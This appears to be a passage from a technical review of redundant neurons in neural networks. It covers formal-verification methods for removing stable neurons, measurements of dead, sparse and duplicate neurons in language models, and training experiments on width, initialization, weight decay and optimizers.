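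The last kind, result-preserving redundancy, applies to classifiers. A neuron is redundant in this sense if replacing it with a linear function does not change the predicted label for any input in the range, even if the output scores change.

Forward and result-preserving redundancy depend on the rest of the network, so removing one such neuron can make another necessary. Removing several of them therefore requires verifying that they are redundant together.

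### Searching for redundant neurons

Lahav and Katz first use MILP to find lower and upper bounds for each neuron's pre-activation. They give the solver ten seconds per neuron. If it runs out of time, the bounds are still valid but wider than necessary. They then remove every neuron that these bounds show to be stable.

Next, they run the network on many random inputs to rule out candidates. If one input switches a neuron on and another switches it off, the neuron isn't stable. A single input on which the replacement changes the label rules out result-preserving redundancy.

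Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, checks the few remaining candidates. To test whether a neuron is always off, Marabou searches for an input that makes its pre-activation positive. If Marabou proves that there is none, the neuron is removed. For forward and result-preserving redundancy, the query contains two copies of the later layers, one with the neuron and one with its replacement, and Marabou searches for an input on which the copies disagree.

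Relaxed-redundant neurons need no such query, because the formula above gives each one's error. Lahav and Katz remove the neurons with the smallest errors first, recompute a bound on the total output error each time, and stop when the bound reaches a limit the user sets.

### Results on a collision-avoidance system

Lahav and Katz, like an earlier team, tested their methods on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with 310 neurons: five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its designers tried to keep the networks small, so the networks may contain less redundancy than most.

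The earlier team, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2020), in *Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification*, looked only for neurons that always output zero. After 20,000 random inputs per network, 1,069 of the 13,500 hidden neurons had never fired. Marabou proved 535 of these redundant and found inputs that activated 15 others. It failed to settle the remaining 519 within four hours each. The proved neurons make up 4% of the total, and even if all the undecided ones were redundant too, the share would be only 7.8%. (Strictly speaking, the proofs show that a neuron's activity never reaches 0.01, because Marabou could not express "not equal to zero". In a test on one network, the choice of threshold made little difference.)

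Lahav and Katz also removed neurons that are always on, which raised the total only to 4.2%. Allowing small errors did not help much either.

| Allowed error per neuron | Neurons removed in total | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 525 |

The increase from 4.2% to 4.9% amounts to removing about two more neurons per network. Each of their replacements has an error of at most 0.01, but the bound on the output error is 525.

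The bound is so large because it assumes that errors never cancel. At each layer, the calculation multiplies every incoming error by the absolute value of its weight and adds up the results. Suppose all weights are 0.2 or −0.2, and one neuron in the first hidden layer has an error of 0.01. Each neuron in the second layer can then be off by 0.002. A neuron in the third layer receives 50 such errors, so its bound is 50 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.02. The bound keeps growing tenfold per layer and reaches 200 at the output. But if the signs of the weights are random, the errors mostly cancel, and a typical error grows only by a factor of about 1.4 per layer and ends up near 0.01. Neurons that are off block part of the error and reduce it further.

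The bounds on the pre-activations may also be wider than the true ranges, which would make the estimated error of each replacement too large. Lahav and Katz acknowledge their output bounds are far from tight. The figure of 525 therefore means that the method cannot guarantee a small error, but the actual error may be far smaller.

### Cutting the input range into parts

Many more neurons become redundant when the input range is smaller. Lahav and Katz halved the range of each of the five inputs three times, which gave 8⁵ = 32,768 parts, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each part. The MILP step alone proved an average of 67.3% of neurons stable per part.

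They ran the remaining steps on a random sample of 50 parts. MILP proved 68.5% of neurons stable, and 100,000 random inputs per part showed that another 26.4% were not. Marabou then proved a further 1.7% stable. On average, the procedure removed 82.5% of all neurons, and Marabou ran out of time on another 7.2%. The 82.5% consists of 70.2% that are stable, whose removal leaves the outputs exactly the same, and 12.3% that are result-preserving, whose removal is only guaranteed to preserve the label. In some parts, the procedure removed every neuron and left a linear function, while in another it removed only 58%.

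A neuron may be always on in one part of the input space and always off in the next, and the original network needs it to tell the two apart, so these results don't mean that 82.5% of that network is redundant. The simplified copies keep about 50 neurons each, or more than 1.6 million in total, compared with 300 hidden neurons in the original. Each input passes through only one copy, which saves computing time, but understanding the whole network would require understanding thousands of linear or nearly linear pieces and how they fit together.

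This approach also works only for networks with few inputs. Halving each pixel's range once in a small image of 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

### Exact removal in image classifiers

A solver may find nothing to remove unless the input range is divided into smaller parts. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) introduced LEO, an algorithm that uses MILP to find stable neurons and removes or merges them without changing the output. They tested it on networks that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, allowing each of the 784 pixels to take any value from 0 to 1. Some of the networks had been trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the training loss and so favours small weights. Each row of the table gives averages over 31 networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

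| ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Always off | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 31% | 47% |

Ordinary training left no stable neurons in the first layer because the weights were large enough, relative to the biases, for some possible image to switch each neuron. Suppose a neuron has 392 weights of 0.03 and 392 weights of −0.03. An image that is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere adds about 11.8 to the bias, and the reverse image subtracts the same amount. The neuron is stable only if its bias is above 11.8 or below −11.8. The proof has to cover both images, even though no handwritten digit looks like either. Serra and colleagues found that the penalty made weights orders of magnitude smaller than the biases, so even extreme images could not switch many of the neurons.

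LEO removed only the neurons that were always off. An always-on neuron is a linear function of the layer below, but if each layer takes input only from the previous one, the network still has to pass that neuron's value along. LEO can merge always-on neurons only if their incoming weights are linearly dependent, and in these networks they were not. Zhong and colleagues avoid this requirement by computing only the combinations that the next layer needs. If the next layer has ten neurons, ten linear neurons can replace any number of always-on ones. With the stronger penalty, ten neurons would replace the second layer's always-on neurons, of which there are about 58. LEO's removal rate therefore understates how much of the network is linear, since 78% of the neurons are stable at that setting.

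LEO solves separate optimisation problems for each neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced an improved version, LEO++, which replaces these with a single problem. LEO++ searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state, on or off, that they have not been in for any earlier input. When no input can put any neuron into a new state, all the neurons seen in only one state must be stable. On networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, LEO++ was typically 183 times faster than LEO.

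The extra speed made it possible to test networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two of 800. In sufficiently large MNIST networks, LEO++ removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections at penalties that did not reduce accuracy. In classifiers trained without a penalty, it again removed nothing. The percentages depend on training details. With two layers of 100 neurons and a penalty of 0.0001, LEO++ removed 3.4% of neurons and LEO had removed 15%, but the networks in the two tests were trained with different batch sizes.

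Small weights are an unreliable sign of redundancy. When Serra and colleagues ranked all connections by weight size, some connections of always-off neurons were among the largest 1%, so a method that deletes the smallest weights first would have deleted them almost last.

The supplement to *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* describes autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) with three hidden layers. A strong penalty roughly doubled their loss but allowed LEO++ to remove around 90% of their neurons. In a few cases the output layer was also stable, and the whole network reduced to a linear function.

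### Larger networks on smaller ranges

Verification can handle much larger networks if the input range is small enough. Zhong and colleagues simplified image classifiers with up to 286,820 ReLU neurons, but only for images in which every pixel differs by at most a small amount from its value in one given image. They estimated the range of each pre-activation with a fast method that replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. This method may miss stable neurons, but it never labels an unstable neuron as stable.

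The simplified networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the originals. The largest shrank to about 7,200 neurons in 3.5 seconds, while a fully connected MNIST network shrank only from 1,536 to about 990. Several of the networks, including the largest, had been trained to resist small changes to their inputs, which may have made more of their neurons stable.

Each image needs its own simplified network, which is valid only near that image. As the permitted changes to the image shrink towards zero, nearly every ReLU neuron becomes stable, because it is either on or off for the original image. The large reductions therefore resemble activation sparsity more than redundancy across a whole dataset. They are still useful for Zhong and colleagues' goal of proving that small changes cannot alter the label, because the proof is faster on the smaller network.

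### Replacing neurons with combinations of others

Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, describe a way to remove neurons that need not be stable or nearly linear. They keep some neurons in each layer and replace each of the rest with a weighted sum of the kept ones. In the semantic version, they choose the weighted sum that best fits the replaced neuron's activity on sample inputs. In the syntactic version, they compare the neurons' incoming weights instead, which requires no data.

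The semantic version preserved accuracy better. In MNIST networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, it removed 80% of neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for an earlier method that merges neurons with similar incoming weights. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall at lower removal rates. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

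Chau and colleagues also prove a bound on the output error. It depends on ε, the largest error in any replaced neuron, and on the largest weight matrix norm ‖W‖, a measure of how much a layer can magnify errors. For ReLU networks with L layers, counting input and output, the bound is

‖W‖·ε·(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a),

where a is ‖W‖ plus a term for the changes to the output weights. Even without that extra term, a network with five layers, ‖W‖ = 10 and ε = 0.01 has a bound of 111. Like the bound for ACAS Xu, it grows rapidly with depth because it ignores cancellation.

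The bound also covers only inputs on which every replacement is accurate to within ε. If ε comes from a sample of images, the theorem guarantees nothing about other images. On new images, errors in individual neurons were usually far below the largest error on the sample, although a few exceeded it.

When the smaller network labels an image differently than the original does, Chau and colleagues can restore some of the removed neurons. In MNIST networks reduced by half, restoring one or two neurons was typically enough to correct the label of a given image, if they tried every removed neuron and picked the most helpful.

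### What proof adds, and why it does not reach language models

A proof covers inputs that a sample may miss, such as a rare combination of aircraft positions. But for inputs that resemble the data, sampling may be almost as reliable. Serra and colleagues found that an average of 32% of neurons in MNIST networks and about 41% in CIFAR-10 networks never changed state on the training images. Only about 1% of these changed state on the test images. A proof is most valuable when unusual inputs matter, or when someone may search for an input that makes the simplified network fail.

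Size is the most obvious obstacle for language models, which can have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Marabou failed to settle almost half of its queries about networks with 300 hidden neurons, and LEO++ exceeded its three-hour limit on some networks with 500.

Language models are also harder to handle mathematically. Lahav and Katz's method covers only piecewise-linear activation functions, whereas GELU and SwiGLU neurons are never exactly linear over a range of inputs. Attention layers also multiply activities together, and the linear constraints above cannot represent these products exactly. A verifier could use upper and lower bounds instead, but the gaps between the bounds would accumulate from layer to layer.

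Even a much faster solver would need a suitable range of inputs. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a range wide enough to include every token also includes countless lists that match no token. Few neurons are likely to be stable over such a range, just as no neuron was stable over all possible images in the MNIST networks trained without a penalty. Checking actual texts one by one is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. A small range around a single text, like those Zhong and colleagues used for images, would be far easier to handle. But a small enough range contains no other text, so a proof would add little to running the model on that one.

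## What neuron activity in language models shows

Nobody can yet prove which neurons in a large language model are redundant, but anyone with the weights can run the model on text and record each neuron's activity. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. The recordings below all come from neurons in the feed-forward layers.

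### Silent neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neuron activity in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. They ran models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, online discussions, court documents, medical abstracts, mathematics and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. OPT uses ReLU, so these neurons output exactly zero on every token, and deleting them would not have changed the model's output on this text.

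Almost all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns their own neuron. Later layers deal with meanings, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to represent many of them.

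A neuron that never fired may be dead, meaning that no text can activate it, or it may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. If tokens were independent draws, a neuron that fires once in 6.7 million tokens would have a 5% chance of staying silent through a sample of 20 million, so a silent neuron probably fires less often than that. But a neuron firing at that rate would have fired about 27,000 times over the 180 billion tokens Meta used to train OPT. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a silent neuron could fire even more often than this estimate suggests.

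Some neurons that look dead may respond only to rare patterns. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that detect specific tokens. Each fires at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens appears, and almost never otherwise. One detects "weather" with and without a capital letter. If a word were missing from the sample, its detector would look dead, and deleting it would do no harm until the word appeared in the input.

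The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons. It rescales its activity after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other OPT models do so before each layer. A seemingly minor design choice can therefore determine whether a model has dead neurons.

### Dead neurons in other models

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in several other models. Most of these use SiLU (also called Swish) or GELU, which almost never output exactly zero. For these models, they called a neuron dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input. They tested only the first, middle and last layers.

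| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Phi-2 also lacks exact zeros, so their absence cannot fully explain the low counts in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Singh and Sajjad suspect that SiLU is responsible, but part of the difference may come from their threshold. A neuron whose pre-activation is always −2 outputs −0.05 under GELU, which counts as dead, but −0.24 under SiLU, which does not. SiLU's output is below −0.1 for all pre-activations from about −3.5 to −0.2. A neuron stuck at −0.24 is as easy to replace as one stuck at zero. The table therefore shows that few SiLU neurons stay near zero on every input,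 but some of the others may be nearly constant.

The results for gated models are also harder to interpret because Singh and Sajjad recorded the output of the activation function, which is only one of the two factors multiplied to produce a gated neuron's output. The neuron's output can be small when this factor is large, or vice versa.

Some newer models have many dead neurons. *Aurora* (2026), which links neuron death to the Muon optimizer, found that about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer of the open model Laguna-XS.2 were dead by its criteria. Another open model, Rnj-1, had a large share of dead neurons in its early layers but fewer than 0.1% in each layer after the tenth. More than 99% of Rnj-1's dead neurons were dead on all four datasets tested, which covered code, mathematics and ordinary language, so they probably don't specialise in one of these kinds of text. They could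 still respond to something rare in all of them.

### Silent on most tokens

A neuron can be inactive on most tokens without being dead, for example if it fires on one token in twenty. Such neurons seem to be the norm in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model. It uses squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU and so keeps its exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the model on about a million tokens and found an average activation sparsity of 92.7%, meaning that only about 1,560 of the 21,504 neurons in a feed-forward layer were active on a typical token. Among the layers they list, average sparsity ranged from 86% to 97%.

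The average varied little from text to text. Even in the least sparse of the 256 sequences, 91.8% of the outputs were zero. Although the number of active neurons was steady, Zhu and colleagues note that different tokens activate different neurons.

Training can make neuron activity much sparser. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty on neuron activity. On average, fewer than 30 neurons per layer are active on a token in this model, though the number varies widely between layers and tokens.

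### How many neurons a model needs at a time

Counting zeros doesn't work for models with SiLU or GELU. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many small activations they could set to zero before the model got worse at its tasks.

For each token and layer, one method ranks the neurons by the absolute value of their activity. It keeps the largest ones until they account for a chosen fraction p of the layer's total absolute activity, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a layer has six neurons with activities 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the absolute values add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the method keeps the first two neurons and sets the other four to zero, a sparsity of 67%.

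Szatkowski and colleagues apply the same p to every layer, try a range of values, and measure accuracy on nine sets of questions and text-completion problems. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For example, a model that originally scored 70% must still score at least 69.3%. The table gives the results for the outputs of gated neurons, averaged over the nine sets. The instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow instructions.

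| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, before tuning | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% |
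| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with size in Gemma and LLaMA but irregularly in Qwen, perhaps because Qwen's depth and width do not grow in step. The larger Gemma models still use more neurons per token, with about 5,600 per layer in the 27B model and 3,400 in the 1B model, but these neurons are a smaller share of the layer.

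To explain the trend, Szatkowski and colleagues measured the effective rank of each layer's activity, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. The effective rank is 2 if activity varies equally in two directions, and about 1.4 if one direction has 90% of the total strength and the other has 10%. Effective rank fell relative to the number of neurons as the models grew, and larger models also needed a smaller fraction p of the total activity. On this account, larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little to any given answer.

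Effective rank can't fully explain the trend. A layer of 1,000 neurons that always have identical activities has an effective rank of 1, but with p = 0.8 the method would still keep 800 of them. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the gates had about the same effective rank as the neurons' outputs but tolerated much less sparsity (53% compared with 74% in Gemma3-27B). Another possible reason for the trend comes from Voita and colleagues' account of OPT. If a larger model can give more patterns their own neurons, each neuron responds to fewer patterns, so a larger share of neurons will be inactive on a particular token.

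Critical sparsity is also a fairly lenient measure, because a model can keep its accuracy while many of its answers change, as Dutta and colleagues' compression experiments showed. It varies by task too. For LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in a masked passage over many steps, critical sparsity was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. However, the method uses the same rule in every layer and ignores the neurons' output weights, so a more careful choice of neurons might allow higher sparsity.

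### The ignored neurons change with the input

The method chooses neurons separately for each token, so a critical sparsity of 74% does not mean that 74% of the neurons are unnecessary. Gemma3-27B would have this critical sparsity if it needed the same 26% of its neurons for every token, and the other 74% could then be deleted. The figure would also be 74% if each token needed an independent random 26%, but then only about 0.2% of the neurons would go unused over a text of 20 tokens.

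In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that the active neurons do change. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons had positive activity at the last token. For each question, they sorted the neurons into four types: active in all ten languages, in several, in exactly one, or in none.

On a test of factual knowledge, almost no neuron kept the same type across all the questions. Fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive in every language on one question stayed that way on all the questions. When Wang and colleagues looked at every token of a question instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive throughout.

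These tests are strict because a single exception can change a neuron's type. A neuron also goes from inactive to active when its activity moves from −0.01 to 0.01, though this may barely affect the output. The results therefore don't show that every neuron matters, only that a neuron's inactivity on one question is poor evidence that it will be inactive on the next.

Szatkowski and colleagues saw a similar change within a single task. As LLaDA-8B filled in a passage, the neurons it needed at each step overlapped less and less with those it needed at the first step. Earlier studies they cite found that in ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, the pattern was relatively stable once the model had read the prompt. An engineer might therefore be able to choose a smaller network for each prompt, but this would not produce one smaller network for all prompts.

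### Apparent duplicates in GPT-2

Active neurons can still be redundant if they duplicate each other. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) came across many apparent duplicates while studying a different question. They used models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from five different sets of random starting weights. Using 100 million tokens of text, they looked for neurons with a close counterpart in the other models. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had one.

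Many of these neurons seemed to have duplicates in the same model. For instance, 105 of them responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, and several neurons often detected the same word. Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations for why a network would use several neurons for one feature when a single neuron with larger output weights could do the same job.

One possible cause of duplicate neurons is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights during training. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have length 1 and its output weights length 2, so its penalty is 1² + 2² = 5. Two copies that each have output weights of length 1 produce the same combined effect, but their total penalty is only 4. Copying lowers the penalty only if the output weights are large compared with the incoming ones. Another possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets activities to zero during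 training and so makes backups useful. However, these models apply dropout to the whole layer's output, not to individual neurons. Some duplicates might also be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful.

Neurons with similar activity may be duplicates, in which case merging them or deleting the extras should change the output little. They may instead respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, in which case merging them would lose the rare features. Or they may form an ensemble, in which each neuron detects the same feature with its own random error and the network reduces the error by averaging. If two neurons have independent errors of equal size, relying on just one makes the error 41% larger than averaging both.

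Gurnee and colleagues favour these last two explanations, because very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights. Some neurons that detected the same word also responded differently to its variants, such as "on" with a capital letter or in the middle of a longer word. The ensemble explanation also has some support from another model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons involved in predicting "an" before a vowel, which contribute unequally but can partly replace each other.

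Comparing weights can miss redundant neurons, however. Two neurons can have quite different incoming weights and still behave identically on real text if the weights differ only in directions along which the layer's inputs never vary.

### What correlation can establish

Most searches for duplicates rely on the correlation between two neurons' activities. If the correlation is r, the best linear function of one neuron leaves 1 − r² of the other's variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.99 leaves about 2%, so a linear function of one neuron can replace the other with little average error. Singh and Sajjad called a pair redundant if the correlation was above 0.8 in absolute value, which can leave as much as 36% unexplained.

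They found 907,352 such pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. A group of n neurons that all correlate with each other forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a single group of about 1,350 neurons would be enough to produce the Phi-2 count, and about 210 would be enough for Llama-2-7B. The same number of pairs could also be spread over many more neurons, so a count of pairs is weak evidence of how many neurons a model could lose.

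A high correlation can also come from a few extreme inputs. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 10 on the marker at the start of a text, which makes up one token in 1,000. On all other tokens, their activities vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their correlation is 0.91, although they share only their response to the marker. Any of the 105 neurons that respond to this marker in GPT-2 might be correlated with each other only for this reason. Recomputing the correlations without the marker would show whether they are.

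Similar descriptions of two neurons are weaker evidence of redundancy than correlated activity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of two neurons in an image classifier, one for the stripes of a zebra and one for those of a striped boarfish. A person might label both neurons "stripes", but the classifier may need both to tell the animals apart.

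A neuron can be redundant even if its correlation with each other neuron is low. If a neuron's activity is the average of 100 independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, but together they determine it exactly. Finding such a neuron requires fitting its activity to many others at once and checking the fit on new text.

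## Training experiments: what makes neurons redundant

Recording a trained model's activity can show that a neuron does nothing, but not why. The neuron may be spare capacity that the task didn't require, or training may have failed to use it, in which case a better training method would produce a better network of the same size. To distinguish these cases, researchers train networks that differ in one condition, such as width or optimizer, and compare their performance and number of redundant neurons.

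### Wider networks

Casper and colleagues varied the width of several kinds of image classifier, from a quarter to four times the usual number of neurons per layer. They did the same with small networks trained on artificial data. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks grew wider.

They measured two kinds of redundancy. To estimate how many neurons are removable, they set random groups to zero and found the largest share they could zero before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To estimate how many neurons are linearly dependent, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. If 100 directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 400 neurons, the other 300 count as linearly dependent.

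Both tolerances are loose. One label in five can change, and the missing 5% of the variance may matter if later weights amplify it. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for estimating how many neurons one could safely remove. Other tolerances gave similar trends.

In trained networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of removable neurons and the number of linearly dependent neurons in all but two cases. The exceptions were linearly dependent neurons in Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and removable neurons in a ResNet56 classifier trained on random labels. Casper and colleagues argue that before training, redundant neurons should make up a fixed share of the network, so their number should only double when the width doubles.

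The number of useful neurons also increased in every network, but by less than a factor of two. For example, suppose 40 of 100 neurons are redundant, and doubling the width multiplies the redundant ones by 2.5. The wider network then has 100 redundant neurons and 100 useful ones, up from 40 and 60.

A wide network doesn't have to contain redundant neurons, even if a narrow one can compute the same function. Casper and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the label equals both the first bit of the input and the parity of the remaining N bits (1 if the number of ones is odd, 0 if it is even). One neuron can compute the label from the first bit. A network that ignores this bit could use 2^N neurons, each detecting one pattern of the other bits, and would need them all. The growth in redundancy is therefore an empirical finding about training.

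However, some of the growth in removable neurons may come from averaging. If many neurons contribute similar amounts to each score, deleting a random fifth of them shrinks all the scores by about the same proportion, and the random differences between scores get smaller as the layer widens. A wide network can therefore keep working after random deletions even when all its neurons contribute. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for a simple additive model in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

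Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Networks of the usual size or larger learned at least 99% of these labels, and the number of linearly dependent neurons still more than doubled each time the width doubled. Growing redundancy therefore does not show that a network has learned something that applies to new images. The result fits the idea of spare capacity, because a network of the usual size could already memorise nearly all the labels and a wider one had more capacity than it needed.

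### Initialization and the two kinds of redundancy

The initial random weights affect which kind of redundancy develops. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNet classifiers with three standard initialization schemes, which differ in how widely the starting weights vary. Schemes that produced more removable neurons produced fewer linearly dependent ones. In the small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights led to the most linear dependence, but with 10 inputs their size made little difference.

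A network can have one kind of redundancy without the other. Casper and colleagues show this by doubling the last hidden layer of a narrow network without changing its output. Let u be the layer's original activity, θ its output weights, v some unrelated activity, and b a large number.

| Activity after doubling | Output weights | Are the added neurons removable? | Are they linearly dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
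| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | yes | yes |
| u and v | θ and 0 | yes | no |
| u and a copy of u | (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2 | no | yes |

The pair of identical neurons described earlier, with output weights 50 and −49, is an example of the last row, with θ = 1 and b = 99. These constructions prove only that such networks can exist, but the AlexNet results suggest that training can make one kind more likely than the other.

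### How much of a wider network does the work

If a network used only as many neurons as its task required, the number of useful neurons would not grow with width. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues tested this idea with individual weights in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024). They trained networks at widths from 0.1 to 5 times a standard size, then repeatedly deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. They call the remaining weights the core of the network.

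The table shows results for fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. The last column is the total number of weights multiplied by the average share in the core.

| Width | Total weights | Share in the core | Weights in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
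| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 |

Schoots and colleagues trained all these networks to the same loss. The narrowest one shows that 17,000 weights are enough for the task, yet the widest has a core 37 times that size. If the core had stayed the same size as in the standard network, it would have made up only 6% of the widest network. The computation apparently spreads over much of the available space, so a trained network may depend on weights that the task didn't require.

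In both studies, wider networks used more of their parts in absolute terms, but the useful share fell with width in fully connected networks and most of the plain convolutional ones. The studies differ on residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Schoots and colleagues found that the useful share was 53% to 55% at every width, whereas Casper and colleagues usually found that the number of removable neurons grew faster than the network. The methods may explain the difference, since one team deleted small weights and measured accuracy, and the other deleted random neurons and tracked individual labels.

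Initialization mattered less for weights. He initialization, which uses larger starting weights, left a somewhat larger core than Glorot initialization. The gap grew with network size but remained small.

### Weight decay and neurons that line up

Training can make neurons linearly dependent by turning their incoming weights toward the same direction. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed this process in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, using a network with one input and 200 ReLU neurons. They trained it on four points from a curve that two ReLU neurons can represent exactly.

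The network fitted the four points by about epoch 450 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that stage its neurons still pointed in many directions, and its output differed from the true curve between the points. Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, then shrank the neurons until about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the neurons had gathered into a few tight groups and the output closely matched the curve. A single neuron can replace each group, just as 3·ReLU(x) replaced ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x) in the four-neuron network.

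The penalty causes this by preventing a perfect fit. A small error always remains at the training points, and this error pulls each neuron towards a direction in which the neuron's output would reduce it more. Xu and colleagues prove that, with n training points, the strength of this pull has at most 4n peaks and troughs as the direction varies. Many neurons therefore have to end up pointing in the same few directions.

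This is the clearest case of redundancy as spare capacity, though the problem is very small. Fitting the curve required only two neurons, but the network had 200, and its predictions improved as the neurons lined up. Small initial weights can produce the same grouping without weight decay, though training takes longer. A wide network with large initial weights and no weight decay may fit the data without any grouping.

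Evidence from larger networks on the role of weight decay is mixed. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes wide image classifiers whose last hidden layer contains "clones", groups of neurons that can each fit the training data almost perfectly without the rest of the layer. Some signs of clones disappeared when the networks were trained without weight decay, even in very wide layers. But weight decay had only a modest effect on the redundancy that Casper and colleagues measured, and many of their networks became redundant without it. Weight decay may matter more for producing clones than for linear dependence in general.

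### Neurons that hardly receive any updates

Neurons can also become redundant because the optimizer, the rule that uses gradients to update the network, makes only small changes to their weights. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues describe how this happens with Muon, an optimizer that several developers of large language models have adopted.

Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients in a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. It sets all the matrix's singular values to 1, which makes the update equally strong in every input direction. This protects neurons with small gradients when the matrix is square. For example, if two neurons, each with two inputs, have average gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), Muon enlarges the second a hundredfold, so the weights of both neurons move by the same amount.

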